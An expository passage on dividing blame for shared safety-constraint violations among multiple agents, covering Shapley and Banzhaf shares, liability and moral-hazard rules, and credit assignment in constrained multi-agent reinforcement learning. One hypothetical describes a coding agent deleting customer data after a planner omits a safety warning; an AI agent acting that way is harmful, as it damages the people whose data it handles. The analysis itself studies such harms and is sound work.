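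Which property to give up depends on what the shares are for. An owner claiming 90 in compensation cares that the shares add up to 90. An engineer deciding how strongly to correct each agent doesn't need the corrections to add up to a particular total, and would worry more about penalizing an improvement. But assigning less blame also carries a risk, because smaller penalties can encourage bad behaviour, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out.

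### Two experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested performance monotonicity on a grid of 64 cells, where two agents control a single figure. The first agent steers towards a goal worth 1, past cells that carry a penalty of 0.5, and sometimes misjudges how dangerous the cells are. The second agent, an overseer, can replace any move with the best one, for a penalty of 0.05. The researchers trained the overseer on models of the first agent's error rate, some more accurate than others. With an accurate model, the overseer does as well as it can given its partner, so a method that blames agents less for performing better should blame it least in that case.

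Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not. The overseer's Shapley share is the average of the loss it could have avoided given how its partner actually behaved and the amount by which the team would still fall short if the partner had made the best of the overseer's actual policy. An overseer that rightly overrides a careless partner would waste money if it did the same to a careful one, and its Shapley share includes this hypothetical waste. A firm that used Shapley shares to penalize a monitoring agent could therefore teach it to intervene too little.

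The second experiment varied how many agents had to cooperate. At each step, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 chose between an upper and a lower path. The team gained a point if the weights on the lower path reached a threshold and lost one otherwise. The threshold was 1, 7, 9 or 10 in the four versions of the game, which required at least one, two, three or four agents on the lower path. All four agents always chose the upper path.

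These rules are simple enough to work out the total blame by hand, as a percentage of the avoidable loss:

| Agents needed | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

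The experiment showed the same pattern. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame once two agents have to cooperate, which is when a shared constraint is hardest to keep. Average participation still assigns some, but the share shrinks as more agents are needed, and with ten it would be less than 0.1% of the loss. The Shapley value always assigns all of the blame, but the grid experiment shows that the way it divides the blame can discourage the right behaviour.

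In the version that needs three agents, the three heavier agents have a combined weight of exactly 9, and any group missing one of them weighs less. The lightest agent therefore contributes nothing, in the sense that adding it to a group never changes the outcome. Every method gives it no blame, although it behaved exactly as the others did.

### The icy junction

The loss to be divided can also be a probability. At the snowy junction that Mu and Najib describe, car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. If both brake, the chance of a crash is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

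Suppose that neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. Better behaviour could have reduced the probability by 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the *attributable value*. Neither car answers for the other 0.12, because the ice would have caused that much risk anyway. Car 1 could have avoided 0.8 by braking alone, and car 2 could have avoided 0.4. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders:

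- Car 1 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48 if it comes second, so its share is 0.64.
- Car 2 adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.88 − 0.8 = 0.08 if it comes second, so its share is 0.24.

The two shares add up to 0.88. Both cars did the same thing, but car 1 bears more than two and a half times as much responsibility as car 2 because it was better able to stop.

Mu and Najib think that ability should count in this way, and there is some evidence that people agree. Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado (2011), in *Blame the skilled*, asked participants to judge teams of darts players with different levels of skill. Participants blamed skilled players more than unskilled ones for losses, but did not give them significantly different credit for wins. The ratings for one player also did not depend on how well the other had played. This is evidence against the idea that people divide blame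 into shares of a fixed total, because one player's share could then grow only if another's shrank. But participants were only giving ratings, and might have judged differently if asked to split a bill.

Taking ability into account causes trouble when owners can choose how able their agents are. If car 2 stopped as reliably as car 1, each car would have a share of 0.48. Worse brakes halve car 2's share to 0.24 and raise car 1's to 0.64. A firm could therefore reduce its own blame and increase its competitor's by running a less capable car.

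The remedy is to count the choice of equipment as one of the owner's actions. Suppose better tyres would have made car 2 as reliable as car 1. Car 2's best alternative is then to fit the tyres and brake, which would have avoided 0.8, and both shares are 0.48 again. So extra blame for the more capable car seems right if nobody chose the difference in ability, as when one car happens to be on a patch of ice, but wrong if the difference comes from one owner's failure to maintain the brakes.

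Mu and Najib also propose making agents care about responsibility by subtracting a multiple of each agent's responsibility from its payoff, and they show how to compute the resulting Nash equilibria. In their worked example, car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. These figures are unreliable because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24 above.

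### Three simulated crashes

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, applied the Shapley value to three common crash patterns. They took the patterns from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007) and recreated them in CARLA, a driving simulator. They divided the road into cells about as long as a vehicle and as wide as a lane.

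One method of dividing blame for a crash supposes that, at a given moment beforehand, some group of vehicles took the safest available actions while the others did what they actually did. It then assumes that every vehicle drives as safely as possible from the next moment on, and calculates the probability of a crash. It repeats this for every moment before the crash, adds up the probabilities, divides the total among the vehicles using the Shapley value, and scales the shares so that they sum to 1.

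| Crash | Shares | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian who is standing still, while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, while an SUV drives in the motorcycle's lane | Turning car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.5 seconds |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.6 seconds |

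The first result is hard to dispute. In the second, the car making a U-turn and the motorcycle share the blame equally because either could have prevented the crash by stopping. Many drivers would blame the car more, but the calculation has no right-of-way rule. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out both law and custom.

The truck in the third case gets no blame because in the model it can only drive on in its lane. If it could also have braked in time, it would have been in the same position as the motorcycle, and the split could have been half and half. So the choice of which actions to include in the model determined the split before the Shapley value was calculated.

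Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision where assigning blame by outcomes alone, without considering the rules, gives a stranger result. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision by acting differently. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. A method based only on outcomes puts more blame on the second driver. The researchers see such methods as a complement to judging people by rules, not a replacement.

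The shares also depend heavily on the assumption that everyone drives safely afterwards. In the simulations every manoeuvre succeeds, so only the last moment at which the crash was still avoidable affects the shares. A driver's earlier speeding adds nothing to their share if someone could still have prevented the crash afterwards. This may be reasonable for a collision between two vehicles, but it is a poor fit for harms that build up through many small decisions. Niu and colleagues say that pile-ups, in which one collision leads to another, would need a different analysis.

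Scaling the shares to sum to 1 hides how much of the harm anyone could have avoided. At the icy junction, it would turn shares of 0.64 and 0.24 into 0.73 and 0.27, as if the ice had played no part.

Computing time also rises steeply with the number of agents. The case with three vehicles took about 30 times as long as the slower of the two cases with two vehicles. Each added agent doubles the number of groups, and the number of possible situations grows quickly too. To save time, Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding every agent that could not have reduced the risk by acting differently on its own. But this brings back the but-for test. When all three agents skip in the backup example, it discards all of them, and nobody answers for the loss.

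### What the other agents would have done

The avoidable losses are an input to the Shapley formula, and different ways of defining them produce different shares. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish responsibility as cause from responsibility as capacity, and divide both with the Shapley value. Suppose again that A backs up while B and C skip. If we count what each group could have avoided given what the others did, B and C have shares of 45 each. If we instead count what each group could have guaranteed whatever the others did, any two agents could have ensured that the record survived. All three then have shares of 30, including A, which did back up. Both sets of shares add up to 90, so we can't choose between the definitions by checking the total.

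One can also divide the blame among individual actions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares what happened with a safe baseline and uses the Shapley value to divide the extra risk among the agents' actions at each step. The shares sum to the total extra risk, and an action that never adds risk gets zero. Adding up the shares for an agent's actions gives that agent's share, and the separate shares show which steps to correct. But the shares depend on the choice of baseline.

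Blame is also harder to divide when agents react to each other. In the backup example the agents choose at the same time, so it is clear what it means to hold B's and C's actions fixed. Now suppose that a planning agent leaves a safety warning out of its instructions, and a coding agent that reads them writes a script that deletes customer data. To find out what the planner could have avoided, we imagine that it had included the warning. If we hold the coder's script fixed, the data is still lost and the planner could have avoided nothing, but if we let the coder write a new script in response to the warning, the planner might have avoided all of the harm.

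*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in teams of language-model agents, which reuse and transform each other's messages, keeping some agents and removing others does not fully define what the shares are supposed to measure. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions from the part that passes through the environment. In the example, the warning's whole effect passes through the coder. An investigator can learn from this how the planner's omission mattered, but not whether the planner or the coder should answer for that part of the harm.

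## Which ways of charging for harm give each agent a reason to take care?

Dividing the blame starts to affect behaviour when principals are charged for their share. Suppose the operator of the backup system charges for a lost record by a fixed rule that every principal knows, and each agent minimises its own principal's costs. Backing up costs an agent's principal 35 plus any charge, while skipping costs it only the charge. The backup example is now a game, and the charging rule determines its Nash equilibria.

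Under the Shapley value, each agent pays 30 when all three skip the backup. An agent that switched alone would avoid the 30 but spend 35 on backing up, so none switches and the record is lost. The cheapest safe outcome, in which two agents back up and one skips, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that stopped backing up would save 35 but pay 45. The rule does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

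Charging each principal a third of the loss, regardless of who skipped the backup, is worse. In the safe outcome, an agent that stops backing up saves 35 and pays only 30, so the safe outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

| Rule | Each skipper pays if two skip | Each skipper pays if three skip | Total collected (two skip, three skip) | Is all skipping an equilibrium? | Is one skipping an equilibrium? |
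|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| Equal thirds | 30 (so does the agent that backed up) | 30 | 90, 90 | Yes | No |
| Shapley value | 45 | 30 | 90, 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal contribution | 90 | 0 | 180, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Average participation | 38.6 | 17.1 | 77.1, 51.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | 45 | 45 | 90, 135 | No | Yes |
| 90 × degree of responsibility | 90 | 45 | 180, 135 | No | Yes |
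| The whole loss from every skipper | 90 | 90 | 180, 270 | No | Yes |

The marginal-contribution row has a counterpart in law. Lando (2018) shows in *But-for Causation with Multiple Injurers* that charging people only for harm that would not have happened without them can allow an inefficient equilibrium as well as the efficient one. Guttel and Leshem argue in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* that proportional shares have a similar weakness when one party's precaution can replace another's.

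The last three rules in the table remove the unsafe equilibrium by collecting more than the loss, which can lead agents to take too much care. If a backup cost 60, two would cost 120, and losing the record would be cheaper. Yet agents facing a charge of 90 each would still make two backups. The Banzhaf charge of 45 happens to be exactly right here, because two backups are worth making only if each costs less than 45.

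If a rule collects too little, the agents may gain by failing together. Average participation collects 51.4 when all three skip, while the cheapest safe outcome costs 70, so three principals acting as a group would choose to lose the record. Under marginal contribution, B and C owe 90 each if only they skip, but nobody owes anything if A is persuaded to skip too.

Even the rules that remove the unsafe equilibrium leave three safe ones, and the agents still have to settle which agent skips. Suppose they can't communicate, and each skips at random with the same probability. Under the Banzhaf charge, each agent skips 53% of the time in the only such equilibrium, and the record is lost 54% of the time. Charging every skipper 90 lowers the chance of loss to 12%. Under the Shapley value, the expected charge for skipping never exceeds 33.75, whatever probability the agents share, so every agent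 skips.

### Naming the owners in advance

One rule still works even though its charges add up to the loss. The operator names two owners in advance, say A and B. If the record is lost and only one owner skipped, that owner pays the full 90. If both skipped, each pays 45. C never pays. A loss requires at least two skips, so at least one owner must have skipped, and the operator collects exactly 90 after any loss.

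C will skip the backup whatever the others do, because it has nothing to gain from making one. A can work this out, so it knows that the record will be lost if A skips too. A would then be charged 90 if B had backed up and 45 if B had not. Both charges are more than 35, so A backs up whatever it expects B to do, and B backs up for the same reason. This is the only equilibrium and the cheapest safe outcome. The rule determines which agent skips, so the agents don't have to guess.

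If all three skipped, though, A and B would be charged 45 each and C would be charged nothing for doing the same thing. The rule gives up equal treatment, one of the properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues proved cannot all hold together. The operator could rotate ownership so that each agent is an owner for two records in every three. The agents would then share the burden equally over time, though still unequally on any one record.

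More generally, *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) shows that the cheapest way to get everyone to work may require unequal rewards, even for agents with the same abilities and costs. In lecture slides from 2024, Winter gives an example with three almost identical agents whose effort costs about 1 each. The best rewards are about 8, 4 and 2, paid if the project succeeds.

These figures fit a project whose chance of success halves with each agent that shirks. If the other two shirk, one agent's effort raises the chance from 1/8 to 1/4, so that agent needs a reward of 8 to make working worthwhile. Once that agent is certain to work, a second agent's effort raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2, so the second needs only 4, and the third needs 2. If all three had to receive the same reward, each would need 8 to rule out everyone shirking, and the total would be 24 instead of 14.

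Winter's rewards depend only on whether the project succeeds, while the named-owner rule also uses the record of who skipped. Both give at least one agent a reason to take care even if the others do not, and the rest can rely on that agent to do so. Equal treatment does not always cost more, however. In *Incentives and discrimination*, Hatakeyama (2025) describes a complementary setting where it does not conflict with incentives.

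### Holmström's theorem

It matters that an owner pays only if it skipped. Suppose the operator instead charged A and B 45 each whenever the record was lost, whether or not they had backed it up. The total would still be 90, but if B skipped, A would pay 45 either way, so backing up would only add 35 to its costs. Both owners skipping would again be an equilibrium.

Economists know the general difficulty as *moral hazard*, in which people take too little care because others bear part of the loss. The standard result is in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) restates it and fills in gaps in the proof.

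A team has n ≥ 2 agents. Agent i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs it vᵢ(aᵢ), and the efforts together produce an output x. For a safety constraint, the output can be the value of the harm avoided. More effort always produces more output, though with no increasing returns, and each extra unit of effort costs the agent at least as much as the last. Nobody can observe the separate efforts, so agent i's payment sᵢ(x) can depend only on the output. The payments always add up to x.

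The efficient efforts are those that maximize output minus the total cost of effort. Holmström proved that if every agent's efficient effort is above zero, no such payment rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

For smooth payment rules, the proof takes four steps:

1. At the efficient point, a little more effort by agent i adds as much output as it costs: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
2. For agent i to choose this effort, the extra payment it receives must also equal the extra cost: sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′.
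3. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′ = 1, so each agent must receive the whole of the last unit of output.
4. But the payments add up to x, so the slopes s₁′, s₂′ and so on add up to 1. With n agents they would have to add up to n.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because a payment rule may have jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The general proof considers a small shortfall in output, ε, that any one agent could have caused by slacking. To deter agent i, the rule must cut its payment by at least the effort cost it would save. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule must cut every agent's payment by enough to deter that agent. Near the efficient point, each agent would save almost ε by slacking. The payments to n agents would therefore have to fall by about nε in total, but output has fallen by only ε. With three agents and a shortfall of 1, total payments would have to fall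 by nearly 3.

The named-owner rule does not contradict the theorem, because its charges depend on who skipped as well as on the outcome. The backup example also gives agents a yes-or-no choice, while members of Holmström's team choose effort on a sliding scale. Legros and Matthews, in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, give an exact condition for full efficiency when payments must sum to the output, and most partnerships with a finite number of possible actions meet it. One reason is that the output usually differs slightly depending on which member slacked, so it can be used to identify who slacked.

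In the backup example, the fixed charges of 45 for A and 45 for B make the safe outcome an equilibrium, but no rule based only on the outcome can remove the unsafe equilibrium. When all three agents skip the backup, the record would still be lost if only one of them made a backup, so every charge would stay the same.

The named-owner rule relies on a log of who backed up, and the log could be wrong. Suppose it independently misreports each owner's choice with probability e, and the owners split the bill if it wrongly shows that neither skipped. If B skips, A expects to pay 45 if it skips too, or 35 + 90e if it backs up, because errors in the log may still make A pay some or all of the loss. A still prefers to back up if e is below 1/9, about 11%. Above that, both owners skipping becomes an equilibrium again.

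### Penalties for the whole group

Holmström's problem has a simple solution if the payments need not add up to the output. In Border's version, each agent receives a bonus larger than the cost of its efficient effort if output reaches the efficient level, and everyone receives nothing if it falls short. The bonuses total less than the output. An agent has no reason to slack while the others work, because it would lose a bonus worth more than the effort it saved.

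*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2007) applies the same idea to damage. It proposes a liability rule for cases such as pollution, where the authorities can measure the total harm but not each party's contribution. Every participant pays for all the *excessive harm*, which is the total harm minus the harm that would have occurred if everyone had taken the right amount of care. Each participant therefore bears the full cost of any harm it adds. If the rule works, there is no excessive harm, so nobody pays anything.

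In the backup example, each of the three principals would owe 90 whenever the record was lost. An agent that is making one of two backups will continue. But when all three skip, an agent that switches alone spends 35 on a backup that doesn't save the record, and still owes 90. The group penalty fixes the problem of shares being too small, but all three skipping remains an equilibrium. Charging 90 only to those who skipped would remove that equilibrium, though it would require the log again.

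Group penalties also leave a surplus that somebody has to keep or destroy. It is hard for a team to commit to destroying it. As Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, once output has fallen short, every member would rather abandon the contract and share what there is. Holmström's answer is to give the surplus to an outsider, who then has a reason to enforce the contract. He saw this as an advantage of firms with partly separate owners and workers over partnerships that distribute everything they produce.

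But the outsider then profits when the team fails. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) offers this as an explanation for why firms more often pay for supervision, although a group penalty would save them the expense. Suppose every agent that skips its backup owes the whole 90, and the record's owner keeps the money. A and B are backing up and C is skipping. The owner secretly offers A's principal 60 for A to skip. A's principal receives 60, saves 35 and pays 90, for a gain of 5. The owner loses a record worth 90 and pays the 60, but collects 180, for a gain of 30. Both gains come at the expense of C's principal, who pays the other 90. The named-owner rule leaves no money for such a bribe, because the record's owner receives exactly what the record was worth.

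The principal must also be able to pay the charge. If B's principal has only 20 left, no rule can make skipping cost it more than 20, so B skips. An operator that names the owners can choose principals with more than 35, or ask for a deposit. Either step is enough to make the agents careful, but doesn't guarantee full compensation if harm occurs anyway.

Rasmusen found that payments can add up to the team's output and still give each agent a reason to take care, if the agents dislike risk enough or can be made to lose enough. Under a *scapegoat* contract, when output falls short, one randomly chosen agent pays a fine, and the others share the fine and the output. Under a *massacre* contract, all the agents except one randomly chosen agent pay fines, and that agent gets the fines and the output.

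Suppose three agents normally produce 60 and receive 20 each, but output falls to 54 if one of them slacks. Each can pay a fine of at most 30. Under the scapegoat contract, an agent then has a two-thirds chance of receiving 42 and a one-third chance of losing 30. Under the massacre contract, it has a two-thirds chance of losing 30 and a one-third chance of receiving 114. The average is 18 in both cases, so an agent that cares only about averages loses 2 by slacking. An agent that dislikes risk loses more, especially under the massacre contract, where the spread is wider. Rasmusen proves that if any contract whose payments sum to the output can achieve efficiency, the massacre contract can.

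The same method could strengthen the Shapley charges. Instead of billing each of the three skippers 30, the operator could draw lots and bill one of them the whole 90. The total is still 90, and equal agents have the same chance of being billed. Unsafe behaviour stops being an equilibrium if a principal would rather spend 35 than take a one-in-three chance of losing 90. A small firm might prefer to spend the 35, but a large one with thousands of such records probably wouldn't.

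Rasmusen acknowledges several weaknesses. The model assumes that output never falls by accident. If it did, the lottery would punish teams that had done nothing wrong, and the massacre contract might lose its advantage. Inefficient equilibria may also remain. And before the draw, everyone would prefer to cancel the lottery, so it has to be held immediately, or even before anyone knows whether output fell short.

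A less harsh remedy is to measure more than one outcome. *Joint production in teams* (Battaglini, 2006) studies teams whose output has several dimensions, such as how late a delivery was and how badly the goods were damaged. Suppose each agent chooses one or more separate quantities. Battaglini's discussion paper divides the total number of these quantities, across all n agents, by n − 1. If the result is less than the number of outcome measures, then, except in special cases, some payment rule is efficient, balances the budget and respects limits on what agents can pay. Otherwise, there is generally no such rule.

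With three agents that each choose one quantity, the result is 1.5, so two measures are enough. Two agents need three measures. With a single measure, the condition fails for any number of agents, which is consistent with Holmström's theorem. When the condition holds, the best payment rule also discourages collusion, and under a further weak condition it removes the inefficient equilibria. A yes-or-no report that a record is lost is close to the least informative outcome measure possible, so engineers have a reason to log more than the final failure.

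A team that cannot reach full efficiency may still come close. Legros and Matthews describe equilibria in which one partner deliberately takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close the team can get depends only on how much the partners can pay.

### Not punishing improvements is a different aim

An agent has a reason to take care only if doing so lowers its charge by more than the agent spends on being careful. Performance monotonicity, the property that improving the outcome never raises an agent's own share, does not guarantee this, although Triantafyllou and colleagues describe methods that have it as "performance-incentivizing".

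In the backup example, the two aims conflict. If only one agent makes a backup, the loss stays the same, so performance monotonicity does not allow that agent a lower charge. The agent spends 35 and saves nothing. Under any charging rule that satisfies performance monotonicity, it is therefore an equilibrium for every agent to skip the backup.

The named-owner rule works because it breaks performance monotonicity. When B and C skip, it charges A 45 for skipping but nothing for making a backup that fails to save the record. If the rule didn't reward a failed backup, neither owner could count on the other. The rule still satisfies a weaker requirement, that an agent's charge never rises when it reduces the loss by changing its action. In this example, any such change saves the record, so all the charges drop to zero.

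The blame shares used here also leave out the cost of care. The Shapley charge of 30 would be enough to stop all three agents from skipping a backup that cost 25, but it is too small when the backup costs 35. A formula that looks fair after an accident may therefore do nothing to prevent the next one, and anyone using blame shares as incentives has to know what precautions cost.

### Agents that count responsibility as a cost

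Mu and Najib propose that agents could also treat their own responsibility as a penalty when choosing what to do, without anyone having to charge them. Each agent decides how much weight to give that penalty. For goals such as avoiding a crash, the memory needed to compute the resulting equilibria grows only moderately with the size of the model, but the computing time may grow very fast. The agents' strategies can be random but depend only on the current situation, so an agent cannot respond to how the others behaved earlier.

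By their definition, each agent that skips in the backup example has a responsibility of 1/3 when all three skip and 1/2 when two do. If λ is below 70, the safe outcome is not an equilibrium. If λ is 90, the penalties equal the Shapley charges, and all three skipping is an equilibrium. It remains one until λ exceeds 105, so these agents have to weigh responsibility over a sixth more heavily than the actual loss to eliminate the unsafe equilibrium.

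The same definition gives equilibria for the icy junction if we assume that each car weighs only its responsibility and the time it loses by braking, which we set at 1. When neither brakes, the shares are again 0.64 for car 1, which has the better brakes, and 0.24 for car 2. When only one car drives on, its responsibility is 0.48 for car 1 or 0.08 for car 2.

| Weight on responsibility (λ) | Equilibrium | Chance of a crash |
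|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Neither car brakes | 100% |
| About 1.6 to 12.5 | Only car 1 brakes | 20% |
| Above 12.5 | Both cars brake | 12% |

Over a wide range of weights, then, the car with worse brakes leaves all the braking to the other. This can be the right outcome, because once car 1 brakes, car 2's braking lowers the chance of a crash by only 0.08, which is worth a cost of 1 only if a crash costs more than 12.5. If λ equals the cost of a crash, car 2 brakes exactly when it should, but car 1 brakes slightly less often than it should, because its responsibility is only 0.64 although its braking alone would have reduced the risk by 0.8.

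A penalty inside an agent's own objective avoids several problems with monetary charges. It leaves no surplus for an outsider to keep, an agent cannot be too poor to bear it, and the penalties need not add up to the loss. A single firm that runs all the agents can set λ as high as it likes, as long as it doesn't make them wastefully careful.

When several firms run the agents, each firm has a reason to set its own agent's λ low. If C's firm sets it to zero while the others set theirs above 105, C always skips, A and B always back up, and C's firm saves 35. If B's firm then does the same, B and C both skip and the record is lost. A still backs up, because it would otherwise share the responsibility. The total cost is 125, the worst result in the example.

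## How can agents in training learn whose action broke the constraint?

If one firm runs all the agents, it can train them together, and no other firm can undercut it by making its own agent careless. But after a violation, the firm must still work out which agent should change, and how. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. They first studied it for rewards. Kushwaha and colleagues describe finding a general solution for safety costs as an open research problem.

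### A price that rises until the agents are safe

In cooperative reinforcement learning, all the agents receive the same reward. Each has a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policies. With a shared constraint, the aim is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward of a run, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. Many algorithms combine the two into one objective:

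J_R − λ(J_C − d)

Here λ is the *penalty multiplier*, a price per unit of violation. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the cost is over budget and falls when it is under, so nobody has to guess the right price in advance.

Suppose the three agents in the backup example learn this way. The reward is −35 for each backup, the cost is 1 if the team loses the record, and the budget is 0.01, or one lost record per hundred runs. At first, each agent backs up the record at random in 5% of runs. The team loses the record in 99.75% of the runs where A skips and in 90.25% of the runs where A backs up. A's backups help on average, but A has to learn this from a cost that is nearly always 1. In the rare runs where B and C save the record while A skips, A gets the same cost of 0 as they do.

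With enough runs, the noise averages out. A backup by A lowers the chance of a loss by 0.095, so it is worth making once 0.095 × λ exceeds 35, or when λ is above about 368. If the agents started by backing up in only 1% of runs, λ would have to reach about 1,770. The agents may then back up too often. If all three keep the same probability, backups stay worthwhile at a λ of 368 until each agent makes them in 95% of runs. The team then spends about 100 on backups when 70 would be enough. It loses only 0.7% of records, which is below the budget, so λ starts to fall.

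How often the penalty weights change also matters. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) compared multipliers that change once per run with penalty weights that change at every step. In their simulated mobile network, each base station has an energy budget and each user a budget for switching stations. The step-by-step weights came close to their final performance after a single training run, but reacted late when budgets were tight. The multipliers spread the budgets better over time but needed more training. Two agents cause each switch, because a user must request it and a station must accept. But all the penalties go into a single reward that every agent shares, so the weights reflect how scarce a budget is but don't identify which agent should use less of it.

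### Changing one agent's action

An older idea is to compare what happened with what would have happened without one agent's action. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed this for rewards in 2001. If G is the team's reward, agent i's *difference reward* is

D_i = G(all the actions) − G(the same actions, but with a fixed default in place of agent i's)

The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so any change by agent i that raises G raises D_i by the same amount. Much of the noise from the other agents cancels out.

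The same formula works for a cost. In the backup example, suppose the default action is to back up. When B and C skip and A doesn't, B and C each have a difference of 1 and A has 0, so training corrects the right two agents. But the formula applies the but-for test, and it fails for the same reason when all three skip. Replacing any one skip with a backup still leaves the record lost, so every agent's difference is 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying that by λ gives zero however high λ climbs, while the saving of 35 still encourages each agent to skip.

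Random exploration can help the agents learn. If B happens to back up, A's skip in that run has a difference of 1. When each agent backs up 5% of the time, such runs make up 9.5% of the total, so the average difference is 0.095, the same effect A could have estimated from the shared cost. Difference rewards therefore make the learning signal much less noisy but no stronger.

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, doesn't need a default action. During training, a neural network called a *critic* sees the whole situation s and the joint action a, and estimates the total future reward Q(s, a). Agent i's signal is

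A_i = Q(s, a) − sum over actions a′ of π_i(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of agent i's action)

where π_i(a′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen a′. The formula compares the agent's action with its own average behaviour while holding the other agents' actions fixed. If Q estimates the cost instead of the reward, the signal is again zero for everyone when all three agents skip.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that respond to prompts. The method reruns a task without one agent and credits that agent with the resulting drop in the score. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reverse of the backup problem can arise when either of two agents would have found the answer alone. Removing one then leaves the score unchanged, so neither gets any credit.

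### Dividing the cost among pairs

Some shared costs divide naturally into smaller ones. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of 3 to 10 simulated agents to spread out over landmarks without colliding. For the landmarks, they used difference rewards, in which each agent's credit is the team's coverage minus what it would be without that agent. Each pair of agents receives the sum of its members' credits.

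Each collision involves two agents, so the total collision cost is a sum over pairs. For each pair, the system learns one estimate of future coverage and another of future collisions, both depending on what the two agents do together. It doesn't have to determine which agent caused a collision, because it searches for a better joint action. The agents then exchange messages to find actions that suit all the pairs.

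The multiplier λ combines the two estimates only when the agents choose their actions, so the operator can change it after training. For example, suppose one action scores 10 for coverage and −5 for collisions, and another scores 9 and −1. The agents prefer the second once λ exceeds 0.25. With three agents, moderate values of λ gave 70–82% coverage at 93–99% safety, a combination that none of the competing methods reached. At values of 5 or more, the agents could dodge so erratically that they caused new collisions.

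This approach would not work for the backup example. If each pair of skips caused a loss of 90, three skips would cause a loss of 270, but the actual loss is still 90. The theory behind the approach also assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own actions, which is false for robots carrying the same payload.

### Updating the agents one after another

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two standard algorithms for constrained teams. Both give each agent its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends on its own action and the situation, so other agents can affect that cost only by changing the situation. For example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger anyone at once, but the resulting traffic may soon do so.

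In each round of training, the agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents made and keeps its own change small, which limits how far it can raise the other agents' costs. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this procedure never lowers the team's reward and keeps every cost within its limit.

The first algorithm, MACPO, approximates this procedure. Each agent looks for the small change that most improves the reward without breaking its cost limit. If no such change exists, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. The second, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses penalty multipliers instead, which makes it simpler to run. In tests where different agents controlled different body parts of simulated robots, both algorithms brought the costs to almost zero. HAPPO, an unconstrained method, always earned at least as much reward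 as the others, but it broke the constraints.

Neither algorithm divides a shared cost among the agents. If each agent's cost is the loss of the record, A, which goes first, finds that backing up alone would not change its cost. If A therefore keeps skipping the backup, B finds the same on its turn.

### Splitting each increase in the violation

SafeDiSTL, from Zheng and colleagues in October 2026, does divide a shared cost. The designers first write the constraint in *Signal Temporal Logic*, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the payload never touches an obstacle". The *robustness* of a run is the margin by which it meets the requirement. In this example, that is the smallest distance between the payload and any obstacle during the run, minus any safety margin, so it is negative if the payload came too close. The cost of the run is the size of its worst violation.

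The method penalizes a violation only by the amount it exceeds the worst earlier one in the same run. Suppose the payload intrudes on the forbidden zone by 1, 3, 2 and 5 cm at four successive steps. The penalties are then 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the worst intrusion of 5 cm, whereas the intrusions themselves add up to 11 cm. The robots therefore get no further penalty while they back the payload out, but they also get none for leaving it 5 cm inside the zone.

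SafeDiSTL then splits each charge. It uses the equations of the simulator to calculate how much the run's robustness would change if one robot had pushed slightly differently at that step, with all the other recorded actions held fixed. The size of this effect is the robot's *sensitivity* z. If the charge at step t is Δc_t and there are N robots, robot i's cost is

c_{i,t} = N × Δc_t × z_{i,t} / (sum of all the robots' sensitivities at step t)

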